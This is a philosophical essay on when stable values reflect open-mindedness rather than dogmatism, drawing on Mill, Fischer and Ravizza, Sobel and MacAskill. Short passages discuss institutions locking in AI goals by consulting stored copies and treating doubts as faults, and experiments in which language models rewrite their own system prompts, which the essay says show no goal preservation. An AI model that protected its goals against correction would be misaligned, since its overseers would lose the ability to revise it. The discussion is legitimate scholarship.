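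Ana can do better than either option by reading about hydrology and avoiding moral philosophy. She could then expect to restore nearly 80 hectares with little risk. She would seem very open-minded, since she would read all day, welcome corrections and abandon a site as soon as she found good evidence against it. But she would never consider whether restoring wetlands was worth devoting her life to, and a test that only checked how she responded to evidence about the world would not detect this.

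Learning facts is hard to separate from revising ends in practice. One of Ana's hydrology books might describe a village that lost its fields to a restored marsh, and reading it might make her care less about marshes. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) notes that human values seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought rather than stored separately from everything else. If so, nearly any experience might shift them, and someone determined to keep her values would have to avoid some facts as well.

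### Goals as provisional estimates

So far, Ana has counted any change in her goal as a loss. She might instead regard the goal as her best current estimate of what she should want, in which case a change could be a correction.

Suppose a year of study has a 40% chance of changing her goal, which was too high when she counted only hectares. She now thinks that three quarters of these changes would correct her goal and the rest would corrupt it. She also assumes that if her goal survives, it was right. She scores her life by how well it serves what she should want. The score is 80 if she studies for a year and then pursues the right goal, 60 if she pursues the right goal without studying, and 10 if she pursues the wrong goal.

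| What reflection would do to her goal | Chance | Score if she reflects | Score if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0.6 | 80 | 60 |
| Correct it | 0.3 | 80 | 10 |
| Corrupt it | 0.1 | 10 | 60 |

On average she scores 73 if she reflects and 45 if she doesn't, so she should now take the year. She doesn't need much confidence in her reflection for this to hold. If c is the share of changes that would be corrections, she scores 52 + 28c if she reflects and 60 − 20c if she doesn't, so reflecting is better whenever c is more than one sixth. If c is zero, she scores 52 if she reflects and 60 if she doesn't, so she is better off not reflecting. Gandhi is in this position because he has no reason to think that a pill that makes people want to kill would correct him.

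The calculation works only if success at one goal can be compared with success at another, which is questionable, and if there is something Ana should want. For an idealizing subjectivist, this is whatever she would want after the right kind of reflection, so she needs some idea of which kind is right before she can estimate c. She may have a rough idea. For example, she might trust a change caused by meeting the villagers more than one caused by lack of sleep.

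In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a result like Good's for people who are unsure what they value. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. Splitting it looks like a loss for each until they think about why they want it. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have everything they care about.

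To prove this, suppose the arborist values splitting the orange at 5 because he hasn't distinguished between ways of splitting it. After some thought he sees two ways, one worth 8 and the other worth 2, which he had been treating as equally likely. The average is still 5, but he can now choose the one worth 8. The best of several options is never worse than their average, so he should expect to gain from thinking whenever he suspects that the options might differ. If each round of thought takes time and effort and the gains shrink, he should stop when the next round probably wouldn't be worth it. He could have good reason to stop even if he expected his values to change a little more.

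London and Mohseni's result requires that a person's present valuation of an option equal the average valuation she expects to have after reflection. Ana can meet this condition if she regards her later judgments as better informed versions of her present ones. If she knew she would come to value wetlands less, and trusted the process that would change her mind, she should value them less now. Gandhi doesn't meet the condition, because he knows how the pill would change his valuation of killing and gives that later valuation no authority. London and Mohseni set such transformations aside and study only how people can specify more precisely what they already care about. Their theorem therefore gives Ana a reason to reflect if she already trusts her later judgment, but it doesn't show whether she should trust that judgment.

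### Making a value unshakeable

At present, people can change their own preferences only clumsily, for example by finding new friends or taking up meditation. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers what might happen if technology let people choose exactly what to believe and want, which he calls strong self-modification. This would be easiest for digital people, since somebody could edit the code that determined their beliefs and preferences.

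A religious zealot might use this technology to make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence could change his mind. A political extremist might prove her loyalty by giving herself an irrevocable preference for her party. MacAskill thinks ordinary people might do similar things under social pressure, such as giving themselves an unshakeable horror of opinions their neighbours consider racist or communist.

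A self-protective preference includes a desire to keep that preference. MacAskill's example is someone who wants to obey a religious teacher and to go on wanting this. Gandhi's opposition to killing is different, because he values it for the lives it saves. He might well take a pill that would make him want to kill if a kidnapper promised to free a thousand hostages in return and the police would lock him up before he could hurt anyone. The disciple wants to keep his preference for its own sake. If the teacher told him to start thinking for himself, a disciple who only wanted to obey would try to do it. One with the self-protective preference would be torn, and might decide that the teacher was testing him.

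Strong self-modification is also harder to detect by extending a person's reflection. If we simulated Ana reading the moral philosophy she had avoided, she might change her mind, but the zealot wouldn't, because he has altered how he responds to whatever he reads.

We could instead start the simulation from the zealot as he was the day before he modified himself, when evidence could still change his mind. This seems better, but he could object that his earlier self chose the modification knowing what it would do. And if the simulated zealot can also modify himself, he may do so within the first week.

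### Value lock-in

A whole society can also fix its values, which Finnveden and colleagues call value lock-in. Powerful people or institutions might adopt many different values before lock-in, but afterward they hold values from a much smaller range and are very unlikely to adopt others. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do the work people do, would make it feasible to preserve detailed values for millions of years.

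An institution that wanted to keep its AI system's goals from changing could store the original system and consult a fresh copy about important decisions. It could also have many copies vote, so that random changes in a few of them didn't affect the result. If a system began to endorse things that less informed versions of itself strongly rejected, or showed signs of doubting the institution's founding principles, the institution could usually find out why and alter the design. This would be a sensible precaution against manipulation, but it would work equally well against a system that had discovered a good objection, because the institution would treat the doubt as a fault to repair.

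In an extreme case, the institution could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, even if this ended progress in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would do this. They also accept that institutions that kept doing philosophy might all end up with similar values, whatever values they started with. If so, very different values could remain stable for millions of years only where somebody had stopped people or machines from thinking about them.

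Avoiding philosophy might not preserve the original goal. In a comment on their summary, the researcher Wei Dai imagines a civilization that has permanently committed itself to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure with the same resources. The argument seems convincing only because of a flaw in how the AI reasons, and the new design would produce something else. Dai doubts that anyone could filter out every such argument, and Finnveden broadly agrees. A civilization with this problem would have a reason to study good reasoning in order to keep its goal.

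A society could also lock in values that allow for change, so permanence alone doesn't make it closed-minded. The Forethought essay's idea of lock-in includes values that specify how they should develop, and a constitution that permanently protected open debate might be an example.

MacAskill observes that it can seem morally reckless *not* to lock in one's values. A liberal might argue this because he doesn't want to risk his society becoming fascist one day, but a fascist can use the same argument to keep hers from becoming liberal. Mary I burned Protestants at the stake, and within a few years Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. Each could have said that it would be irresponsible to leave the country's faith to chance. People with any values can use this argument, so it doesn't help to decide which values deserve protection.

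### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

There is some evidence about what AI systems do when they can change their stated values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt and could test new versions before adopting them. Across 54 runs, all six models kept returning to much the same values, especially honesty, clarity and curiosity. In one run, GPT-4o produced over a hundred versions without declaring itself finished, and these values persisted while the wording kept changing. Two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, often after only a few versions.

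These experiments show that stated values can persist, but they don't show that the models were trying to protect them. Nobody threatened the models' values. The experiments also left each model's trained network unchanged, and a network that has learned to write about honesty will probably keep doing so even if it has no preference about its future values. Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not whether the models became more or less honest. Evidence of goal preservation would require a model to give up something else it wanted in order to prevent a change, or at least to treat changes to its values differently from other changes.

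### When it is reasonable to protect a goal

Gandhi seems right to refuse the pill, so protecting a value doesn't prove that someone is closed-minded. A murderer could use the same reasoning to refuse a pill that would make him peaceful. Because we share Gandhi's view that peace is better than murder, we would like the murderer to take his pill, but that doesn't show which of them is more open to reasons.

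A better explanation for Gandhi's refusal is that the pill would make him want to kill whether or not there were any good reasons to. The same chemistry could have made him want to collect stamps, so by refusing it he isn't avoiding any consideration that might count against his pacifism. A pill that wore off would be less alarming, since he could recover his old values and think about what had happened, though he might do a lot of harm before then.

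Suppose somebody offers Gandhi a book which argues that violence is sometimes the only way to prevent a massacre. He could use Omohundro's steps to refuse it, just as he could with the pill. If the book persuaded him, he might support a war and people would die, which would be bad by his present values. But refusing the book is harder to defend, because it may persuade him by pointing to something he already cares about, such as the people the massacre would kill.

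Books can also manipulate their readers, so Gandhi needn't read everything. A doctor may turn down dinners from drug companies because she knows that free dinners influence what doctors prescribe. She is protecting her judgment without avoiding evidence, because she still reads the trials of the companies' drugs. Similarly, if Gandhi worries that the author's eloquence will carry him away, he could ask a friend to summarize the argument in plain prose. That worry would not justify refusing to read the summary too.

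## What a test of stability must require

Gandhi isn't closed-minded if he would respond to a good argument in his friend's summary. We can't tell whether he would just from knowing whether his pacifism has survived so far.

### Why survival is the wrong measure

Suppose we give people ten arguments against something they value, five of them sound and five containing a mistake of fact or logic. A careful reasoner changes her mind, at least a little, in response to four of the sound arguments and one of the flawed ones. A dogmatist doesn't change his mind in response to any of the ten, while a gullible person changes his in response to all of them.

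If we looked for values that survive all ten arguments, we would mostly find dogmatists. Assuming that the careful reasoner's responses are independent of one another, the chance that none of the arguments moves her is

0.2⁵ × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.0001

Suppose a million people take the test, of whom 99% are careful reasoners and 1% are dogmatists. About 100 careful reasoners keep their values, along with all 10,000 dogmatists, so about 99% of the people with "stable" values are dogmatists. Better arguments would make this worse, because they would sway more of the careful reasoners but none of the dogmatists.

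A more useful measure is how well a person discriminates between good and bad arguments:

discrimination = share of sound arguments that move her − share of flawed arguments that move her

| Person | Moved by sound arguments | Moved by flawed arguments | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reasoner | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Dogmatist | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Gullible person | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The dogmatist and the gullible person get the same score, though they seem like opposites, because neither responds to the quality of an argument.

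To use this measure, we have to sort arguments into sound and unsound without first deciding which values are correct. We can call an argument sound for a person if its factual claims are true, its conclusion follows, and it appeals only to values she already holds. The argument that made Caligula stop sparing his sister may have been sound for him, though its conclusion was horrible. Some arguments will be hard to sort because people disagree about what follows from a value.

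Ten arguments are also too few, because someone who tossed a coin each time to decide whether to change his mind would score 0.6 or more in about one of every 18 tests.

People can be open-minded about most things and closed about one. A judge might score 0.6 for open-mindedness on tax law and zero on her religion, so an average over all subjects would hide the problem. Comparing her score on religion with her score on subjects where she has nothing at stake would reveal it, and we wouldn't have to choose a pass mark.

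We should also test people with arguments *for* what they value. A woman might find most of the flaws in arguments against her values, scoring 0.6, but none of the flaws in arguments for them, scoring zero. This is the unequal scrutiny that Kelly described, and we would miss it if we tested only whether good counterarguments could change her mind.

The measure still covers only how people respond to arguments that someone presents to them. It doesn't cover which arguments they avoid, whom they trust, or how they came to be the way they are, so an openness condition needs several other requirements.

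### How much must be able to change a value

The simplest requirement is that something could change the person's value. In the notation used earlier, R(v, e) must differ from v for some input e. This is far too easy to satisfy, because even a believer who would give up his creed only if an archangel told him to would pass.

A test that required every input to change a value would be far too demanding, since only a gullible person would pass. Even requiring every sound argument to change it would exclude a careful reasoner who misses one sound argument in five.

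Philosophers of moral responsibility have faced the same choice between "some" and "any". In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) argue that people are responsible for an action only if whatever produced it was responsive to reasons. They think it is too strict to require that the person would have acted differently whenever there was sufficient reason to, and too lenient to require only that she would have done so in one possible situation.

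*Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) retells an example from Fischer and Ravizza. Eric recognizes that a price of $1,000 is a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but he sees no such reason in a price of $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000, so he doesn't seem to understand why $1,000 is a reason not to buy. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require a person to recognize reasons in a pattern that someone who knew her beliefs and values could understand. For her actions, they require only that she act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation, and Michael McKenna thinks one is too few.

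Coates and Swenson add that responsiveness comes in degrees, depending on how different things would have to be before the person responded. Marcia promised to collect you from the airport but is too depressed to get off the couch. She would have got up if her flat had been on fire or someone had offered her a million dollars. Thomas breaks the same promise because he wants to watch a film he has already seen many times. It would presumably have taken much less to make him come, so we blame him more.

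Both ideas carry over to values. The elder brother would have changed his mind if his mother had twice wandered onto a main road, which could easily have happened, whereas the believer's archangel is a very remote possibility. The elder brother's responses should also form a pattern. If two such incidents would change his mind, three should as well.

Considerations that a person could realistically come across must be able to change the value, and stronger ones must tend to change it more than weaker ones of the same kind. The test should require a stronger response to reasons than Fischer and Ravizza do, because it is meant to show whether reflection is working, while they want to know who is to blame. Suppose a man admits that his feud with a neighbour began with a misunderstanding, and that this is an excellent reason to end it, but his desire for revenge never weakens. He recognizes reasons,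 but they don't affect what he values.

### Independent grounds for trust

The teenager in Nguyen's echo chamber is hard to classify by this requirement. She would change her mind if people she trusted gave her good evidence, but none of them ever will. Her problem is easier to see in how she decides whom to trust.

A test of stability can use a rule that the philosopher Norman Daniels proposed for reflective equilibrium, which is that background theories must have some support that doesn't come from the judgments they are supposed to back up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rule with someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off and adopts this as a principle of justice. He then claims that two theories also support the principle: that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. But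 he accepts the second theory only because of his original conviction, so the theories add no support.

A cult member reasons in a circle if she distrusts outsiders because they deny the creed, and then dismisses their denial because she distrusts them. A test of stability should therefore require people to judge sources at least partly on grounds independent of the creed. It should not require full independence, because nobody can choose whom to trust without using some of their own opinions. Doctors, for example, rely on medical knowledge when they decide not to believe faith healers.

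One way to check whether a cult member judges an outsider independently of her creed is to show her his record on subjects the creed doesn't cover. Perhaps he has repaid every loan, given honest advice about cars and admitted his mistakes. If none of this makes her trust him any more, she isn't judging him independently.

It was reasonable for the teenager to trust her parents at first. But Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, distinguish the credibility a commitment has when inquiry begins from the credibility it has independently of how well it fits with everything else. A commitment can start with some independent credibility and lose it later. A child has good reason to believe her parents about whom to trust. If at twenty she believes them only because she thinks they are right about the creed, and believes the creed only because they taught it, that early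 credibility no longer supports her beliefs.

Moral advisers are harder to check than car mechanics, but we can still find out whether they tell the truth about facts and whether they stand to gain from their advice. We can also ask an adviser's opponents whether the adviser describes their views accurately. An adviser who regularly misdescribes opposing views is unreliable about something that matters to moral arguments, whichever morality is correct.

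### Challenges the person has met

If someone has never faced a serious objection to her values, there is little evidence of how she would respond to one. This matters because, as John Stuart Mill argues when defending free discussion in *On Liberty* (1859), people make mistakes and can trust their judgment only when the means of correcting it are close at hand. He distinguishes between presuming an opinion is true because nobody has refuted it despite every opportunity, and assuming it is true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it.

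Mill thinks a person's judgment deserves confidence if he listens to whatever people say against him, learns from what is just, and works out what is wrong with the rest. Such a person would score well on discrimination. Mill uses "assumption of infallibility" to mean deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, and he doesn't object to people simply feeling sure.

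He thinks it isn't enough to hear objections from teachers who have already prepared the replies. One has to hear them from people who believe them and will defend them as well as they can. Daniel's elders could summarize the case for speaking to his sister, but she would probably argue it better.

A test of stability must also require people to consider whether objections to their beliefs might be right, not just to encounter them. Mill points out that the Catholic Church allowed trusted clergy to read heretical books in order to answer them. A priest could read every such book for this purpose and know the objections very well without ever considering whether one of them was right.

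Mill also sets an impossible standard when he recommends hearing people of every variety of opinion, so we need some way to tell which challenges are relevant. A test can start with whatever changed the minds of people who once held the same value. Someone who values obedience to her church should hear from people who left it. Ana, who read about hydrology but avoided moral philosophy, should talk to someone who gave up restoring wetlands because of what it did to a village. The elder brother needn't read a tenth letter that repeats the first nine, because he has already met that challenge.

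Mill was concerned with truth, and an idealizing subjectivist doesn't believe in independent truths about value. But she can still be wrong about what she would value after further reflection. Much of her evidence about how she would respond to other objections comes from how she has responded to objections so far.

### Manipulation and insight

A person's values may also be stable because somebody has manipulated her. One sign of manipulation is that the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. We could test an orator for this by asking him to defend the opposite conclusion and seeing whether the crowd left just as convinced. If it did, people's agreement with him would be evidence of his skill, but not of the merit of his conclusions.

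Costello and his colleagues found that a language model could talk people into conspiracy theories about as well as out of them. When the researchers restricted the model to accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories, so its success depended more on whether it was arguing for or against them.

This check also flags some things we don't consider manipulation. A man who loves the town he grew up in would probably have loved a different town if he had grown up there. If he had had a different daughter, he would have loved her instead. This doesn't make his love for his daughter suspect, perhaps because he never concluded that she deserved it more than other children do. The check seems to work better for opinions than for attachments.

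It also misses some apparent manipulation. The novel that turns altruists into egoists may work because of its content, so that a version with the opposite message would just be dull. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing, while its readers think it helped them see the truth. Similarly, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss might come to value bliss above everything else. The machine affects the brain through the same kind of reward as travel, good food and love, only more strongly. These people may have become addicted or discovered how good bliss is.

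We can ask some further questions about such cases:

- Can the reader explain what the novel showed her, and would a plain summary have some of the same effect?
- Does the effect last once she knows how the author produced it?
- Does she still respond to good arguments for altruism?

If a novel turns a reader against generosity by making every generous character ridiculous, its effect may fade when she notices this. But perhaps the novel made her realize that she had been helping people mainly to be admired. She can check this by seeing whether she still wants to help when nobody will know.

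The bliss machine does badly on the question about summaries, but so would a piece of music or having a child. It might help to wait until someone had been out of the machine for several months and any craving had passed. If she still ranked bliss above everything else and could discuss this calmly, it would be harder to call her an addict.

Some readers of the novel might pass all these checks and still be egoists. An idealizing subjectivist can't appeal to an independent truth about value to show that the book misled these readers. It seems right to count their change of mind as a result of reflection, even though their former selves would have hated it.

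### How the question came to be closed

Several philosophers think that whether a value is a person's own depends on how she acquired it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) calls such views historical accounts of autonomy, or self-government. Philosophers often support them by imagining psychological twins, such as two women who are psychologically identical and equally devoted to their work. One became devoted over twenty years, while brainwashers made the other devoted last night. If only one of them is autonomous, the difference must come from how they became devoted.

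On John Christman's account, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire only if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended. Christman also requires that nothing was preventing her from reflecting. This improves on self-ratification because present approval isn't enough. The patient who wants nothing but paperclips approves of her treatment now, but she isn't autonomous with respect to that desire if she would have resisted while the treatment was changing her.

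Someone's upbringing can also determine whether she resists it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that oppression can distort people's judgments about their desires as much as the desires themselves, and that requiring further judgments about those judgments threatens an infinite regress. A man whose parents taught him never to question his opposition to slavery might examine his upbringing and approve of all of it, because they also taught him what a good upbringing looks like. He may therefore meet a historical requirement even though he is clearly dogmatic.

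The history of how a person came to treat a question as closed is more useful for judging whether she has good reason to do so. A recovering gambler may refuse to discuss systems for winning at roulette because he has tried several and lost his house. If he forgot this and then learned it again, he would still have good reason to refuse. If a woman learned that she had stopped asking about her church's rules because her teachers punished her for asking, she would have a reason to start again. So we can require that a person could reasonably leave the question closed if she knew how it came to be closed.

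People can also stop asking questions without anyone forcing them to. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that adjust to what is available without the person noticing, and contrasted them with desires that people deliberately shape in themselves.

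Doubts can adapt in the same way. Daniel would lose a great deal if he acted on his doubts. After ten years he may have none left and sincerely say that he is content. We could learn more by asking whether his doubts would return if his sister offered him a job and somewhere to live.

Adaptation isn't always a defect. A runner who loses a leg may take up chess and come to love it. She might return to running if a new treatment made it possible, but that wouldn't mean her love of chess had been false.

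Some critics want a stricter rule, under which people who embrace a life of obedience aren't autonomous, however they came to choose it. Like a rule against cruel values, this would judge people by what they value, and it would exclude a nun who had spent years considering the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that people disagree deeply about such lives, and that the historical accounts are already rather demanding. Many victims of oppression might not count as autonomous under those accounts because something prevented them from reflecting.

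### Different orders and starting points

Mill observed that the same causes that make a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Accidents of this kind influence professional philosophers too. A 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that the order and wording of moral questions affected philosophers' answers. Neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect.

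If a person considered the same material in different orders and ended up with similar values each time, that would be reassuring. Even ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders, which is too many to try. But if we could simulate the person, we could test 20 orders chosen at random. If all 20 led to the same result, we could be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of all the orders would lead to a different one. A real person can't repeat the test this way, because she would remember the arguments from the first time. She can only compare herself with similar people who met them in a different order.

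A test of stability shouldn't require every value to come out the same. A woman who loves her husband might have married somebody else if she had moved to a different city, and that needn't trouble her. But she would probably be troubled to learn that her view of the death penalty depended on which of two lecturers spoke first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry about bias as a worry that people's judgments vary with factors they themselves consider irrelevant, and she probably considers the order of the lecturers irrelevant. So the test can require a value to come out the same only when the person thinks the order shouldn't matter.

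A believer could reply that the order does matter, because providence led him to the right church first. But he would need a reason to believe this that doesn't depend on the creed he learned there. Otherwise, he would be using the creed to support itself.

We can also vary a person's starting point, for instance by changing her first teachers or her mood, but if we vary all her values, we can't expect her reflection to lead to the same result. Caligula and Gandhi may never agree, however long they reflect. Reaching the same result doesn't show that a person is open-minded, since a complete dogmatist ends up with the same values whatever order he hears the arguments in.

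### Keeping the ability to reconsider

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), some philosophers think that self-governing people must be able to change their minds when they discover good reason to. If someone's education had removed her ability to question her attitudes, her "programmers" would govern her. But others think a person can act autonomously on a desire so central to who she is that she couldn't will to resist it.

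A test of stability can leave this dispute about autonomy open. If a person can't reconsider a value, the fact that she still holds it is no evidence of whether she would keep it if she could reconsider it.

The problem becomes severe when reflection goes on for a long time. Suppose that in each year of a simulation there is a 1% chance that the person does something that permanently closes her mind, such as making herself certain of a religion. The chance that her mind is still open after a thousand years is

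0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

So she will almost certainly end up with closed values, which will then be perfectly stable. Examining her values at the end wouldn't be enough, because by then there would probably be nothing open-minded left to examine. The procedure has to rule out steps that lead to closed values from the beginning. As one precaution, a single copy of the person could try a risky experience, and other copies could then check whether she still responded to reasons.

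This requirement allows people to restrict what they do. A gambler who asks casinos to ban him can still conclude that the ban was a mistake. It also allows some irreversible changes. Becoming a parent may permanently change what a woman cares about, but she can still ask whether she cares about the right things. An addictive drug is different if it would make her unable to take any objection to it seriously. If she refuses the drug for this reason, she is protecting her ability to reflect.

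### Applying the requirements

The table applies these requirements to six cases. The creed-holder dismisses every doubt as a temptation, as Daniel's elders do. The echo-chamber member is Nguyen's careful teenager, and the zealot has already modified himself so that no evidence can change his mind.

| Requirement | Creed-holder | Echo-chamber member | Zealot | Caligula | Gandhi | King |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
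| Realistic considerations could change the value | No | Only if insiders offered them | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Trust has some independent grounds | No | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The person has met relevant challenges | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | If he reads the summary | Yes |
| Nobody manipulated the person | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any closure has an acceptable history | Unclear | Unclear | By his own standards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
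| Order makes little difference | Probably not | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| The person can still reconsider | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No single requirement clearly excludes all three closed minds. The creed-holder fails because no realistic doubt could change his mind. The teenager has read her opponents and would respond to evidence from people she trusts, but her reasons for trusting them depend on the creed.

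The zealot does well on several of the requirements. He wasn't manipulated, he may accept what he did to himself, and he would reach the same conclusion in whatever order he heard the arguments. He fails because nothing can now change his mind. The requirement to keep the ability to reconsider would have ruled out his self-modification in advance, while the other requirements might not have.

The requirement of having met relevant challenges excludes the younger brother, who never opened his cousin's letter, and Ana, who stayed away from moral philosophy, but it doesn't clearly exclude any of the six. The manipulation and history requirements exclude the paperclip patient.

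Caligula passes because we have imagined him as someone who reflects well. Gandhi can pass even though he refuses the pill, but if he also refused to hear any argument for violence, he would fail for the same reason as Ana.

King was a real person, so we have to judge him by his record, which suggests he had an open mind. It is harder to say what could have persuaded him that black people deserved fewer rights than white people. There may be no good argument for that conclusion, and if so, the fact that he never met one isn't evidence that his mind was closed.

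### Convictions that nothing seems able to change

Most people would say that nothing could persuade them that torturing someone for fun is acceptable. This doesn't make them dogmatists. They also couldn't say what would persuade them that two and two make five. Mill accepted that students of geometry needn't hear from opponents, because all the arguments are on one side. He thought morality was different, but he had disputed questions in mind, and hardly anyone disputes that torturing someone for fun is wrong.

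Baumberger and Brun offer another explanation of why the conviction is so firm. They argue that if a theory implied that it was right to hurt others for one's own enjoyment, we would keep our convictions and conclude that the theory wasn't a moral one. This seems correct, although Caligula could agree and say that he then isn't interested in morality.

We can't measure discrimination in the usual way, because there may be no sound arguments against the conviction that we could use to test people. But we can ask whether the conviction would change if the facts were different. Suppose a woman objects to torture for fun because of what it does to the victim. If the victim turned out to be a simple robot with no experiences, like the man's puppy, she would lose that objection. She would also distinguish torture from painful surgery that saves a patient's life. Her conviction depends on reasons,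 even though no realistic discovery would make her approve of torturing people for fun.

Another woman is also convinced that torture is wrong, but only because her father told her so. If he had told her it was fine to torture foreigners, she would believe that, and hearing them scream would not change her mind. Her conviction is a spurious fixed point, like that of the man whose parents taught him to oppose slavery.

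The first woman doesn't need to be able to explain this. Many decent people can't say why torture is wrong, but their judgments about particular cases follow the victim's suffering closely enough for someone else to see the pattern. She also doesn't need to treat the question as open or keep reading new defences of torture. But if she learned that lobsters probably feel pain, she would have a reason to stop boiling them alive, and we could check whether she stopped.

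## Whether openness can be required of someone who rejects it

The woman who objects to torture because it hurts the victim would probably accept that news about whether lobsters feel pain ought to matter to her. But some people have considered whether to stay open to new reasons about their most important values, and have decided not to.

Hannah belongs to a small, strict church. She keeps its fasts, teaches its children and sits up at night with its dying members. A friend offers to lend her some books that have led several intelligent believers to lose their faith. Hannah thanks him and declines, though she doesn't think that the books are full of lies or that the devil sent him. She thinks that faithfulness is part of a good life, and that a woman who would leave God for a good enough argument was never faithful to him. She thinks the same of a husband who would leave his wife for a good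 enough offer.

Hannah wishes outsiders well and would never hurt anyone for her church, so she is not a fanatic. But she avoids the challenges that changed the minds of people like her, so she fails a test of stability that requires openness. She might reasonably ask why she should care about failing it.

### The forcing objection

Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes the intuition behind theories that base a person's good on her desires: the goals by which we judge her life must not be completely alien to her own. Idealizing subjectivists share this intuition, and Hannah can turn it against them:

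1. What is valuable for Hannah depends only on her own attitudes.
2. One of her strongest attitudes is that she shouldn't put her faith up for revision.
3. An openness condition disregards the outcome of any reflection that respects this attitude.
4. So what is valuable for her now depends partly on an attitude she rejects, which is the theorist's preference for open minds.

A moral realist can answer that open-minded people are more likely to find the truth about value, but a subjectivist has no such truth to appeal to. The philosopher David Enoch illustrates the problem with a watch, in a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's online summary of the debate about informed desires. It makes sense to put fresh batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading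 would be right and there would be no need to replace the batteries. Similarly, if Hannah's attitudes make things valuable for her, it is unclear what improving those attitudes would achieve. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, raises a similar question for subjectivists: why should anyone follow an idealizing process she doesn't endorse instead of the one she prefers?

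A harder case is someone who would rather end all inquiry early and stay ignorant. If we work out their idealized values by supposing they are fully informed, we override what may be their firmest preference, but if we respect that preference, their "real" values may rest on falsehoods forever.

"Force" is too strong a word in one respect, because nobody has to make him or Hannah read the books. We can ask, without telling people anything, what they would want if they knew more. And when Hannah fails the test, we learn only that the survival of her faith so far is poor evidence that it would survive reflection. But an idealizing subjectivist needs more than this result, because she thinks that something is valuable for Hannah. If neither Hannah's present values nor the ones she would reach by her own route determine what it is, then a route that somebody else chose must determine it.

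### What Hannah wants to be true

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends subjectivists against Enoch. A woman may want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Sobel thinks her desire is, in a sense, for a marriage she falsely imagines rather than the one she would really have. We give her information so that her desire can respond to its actual object. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream a taster likes best. The testers clean the taster's palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure the taster is equally hungry each time, and they can do all this without an opinion about which flavour the taster ought to prefer.

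Bernard Williams gives a different answer, which Sobel rejects, that anyone who deliberates rationally has a general interest in being well informed. The man who wants to end all inquiry seems to lack that interest. Sobel's own argument requires only that the man want something, since he can be wrong about what that thing is like.

Hannah wants to serve God, not just to perform the rituals. Paul told the Corinthians that their faith was in vain if Christ had not risen, and many believers would agree that it matters whether he had. So we can ask Hannah whether she would want to have lived as she has if there were no God. She can answer this without doubting or reading anything.

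If she says no, her own attitudes imply that her faith should depend on the facts, so the theorist hasn't imposed that requirement on her. She probably also refuses to read the books because she thinks God wants her to, so her refusal depends on the same belief. If she says yes, because the children and the dying needed her anyway, this argument gives us little reason to revise her values. But the books are also less likely to undermine those values, since she could lose her belief in God and keep them.

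She might also say that she wants God to exist but, if he doesn't, would rather not find out. Many people feel the same way about whether their husbands are faithful. That is a good reason not to tell them about an affair, but a woman who would rather not know still wants her husband to be faithful.

But this seems to require only accurate beliefs, and an openness condition requires more. Hannah might know every fact about God and the church and still refuse to consider whether her fasting was unfair to her family.

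### Whether valuing something invites correction

Another reply is that to value faithfulness, and not just crave it, Hannah must take it to be worth valuing. If so, she already accepts that she could be wrong about whether it is, so she can't consistently refuse all correction.

Whether this reply works depends on which of two kinds of motivation, distinguished by MacAskill and Moorhouse, a person has. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she would switch on learning that something else was better, she is motivated *de dicto*, by wanting to do whatever turns out to be best. If she would carry on regardless, she is motivated *de re*, by the poor themselves. The reply works when her motivation is *de dicto*, but when it is *de re* she doesn't much care whether helping the poor is best, though she seems to value it just as highly.

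Many of our attachments are like hers. In another of their examples, you are choosing a birthday present for your partner and suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger. Most people would still buy the present, and it would be odd to conclude that they don't really value their partners.

The second Alice is open to some correction, since she would want to know if her donations were making poor people poorer. Valuing something involves being open to correction about what it is like, which is roughly what we already had from Sobel's argument, but not necessarily about whether to value it. Even the first Alice needs an account of what makes one thing better than another, and for an idealizing subjectivist this leads back to the circularity of idealized attitudes.

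### Openness as a condition of power

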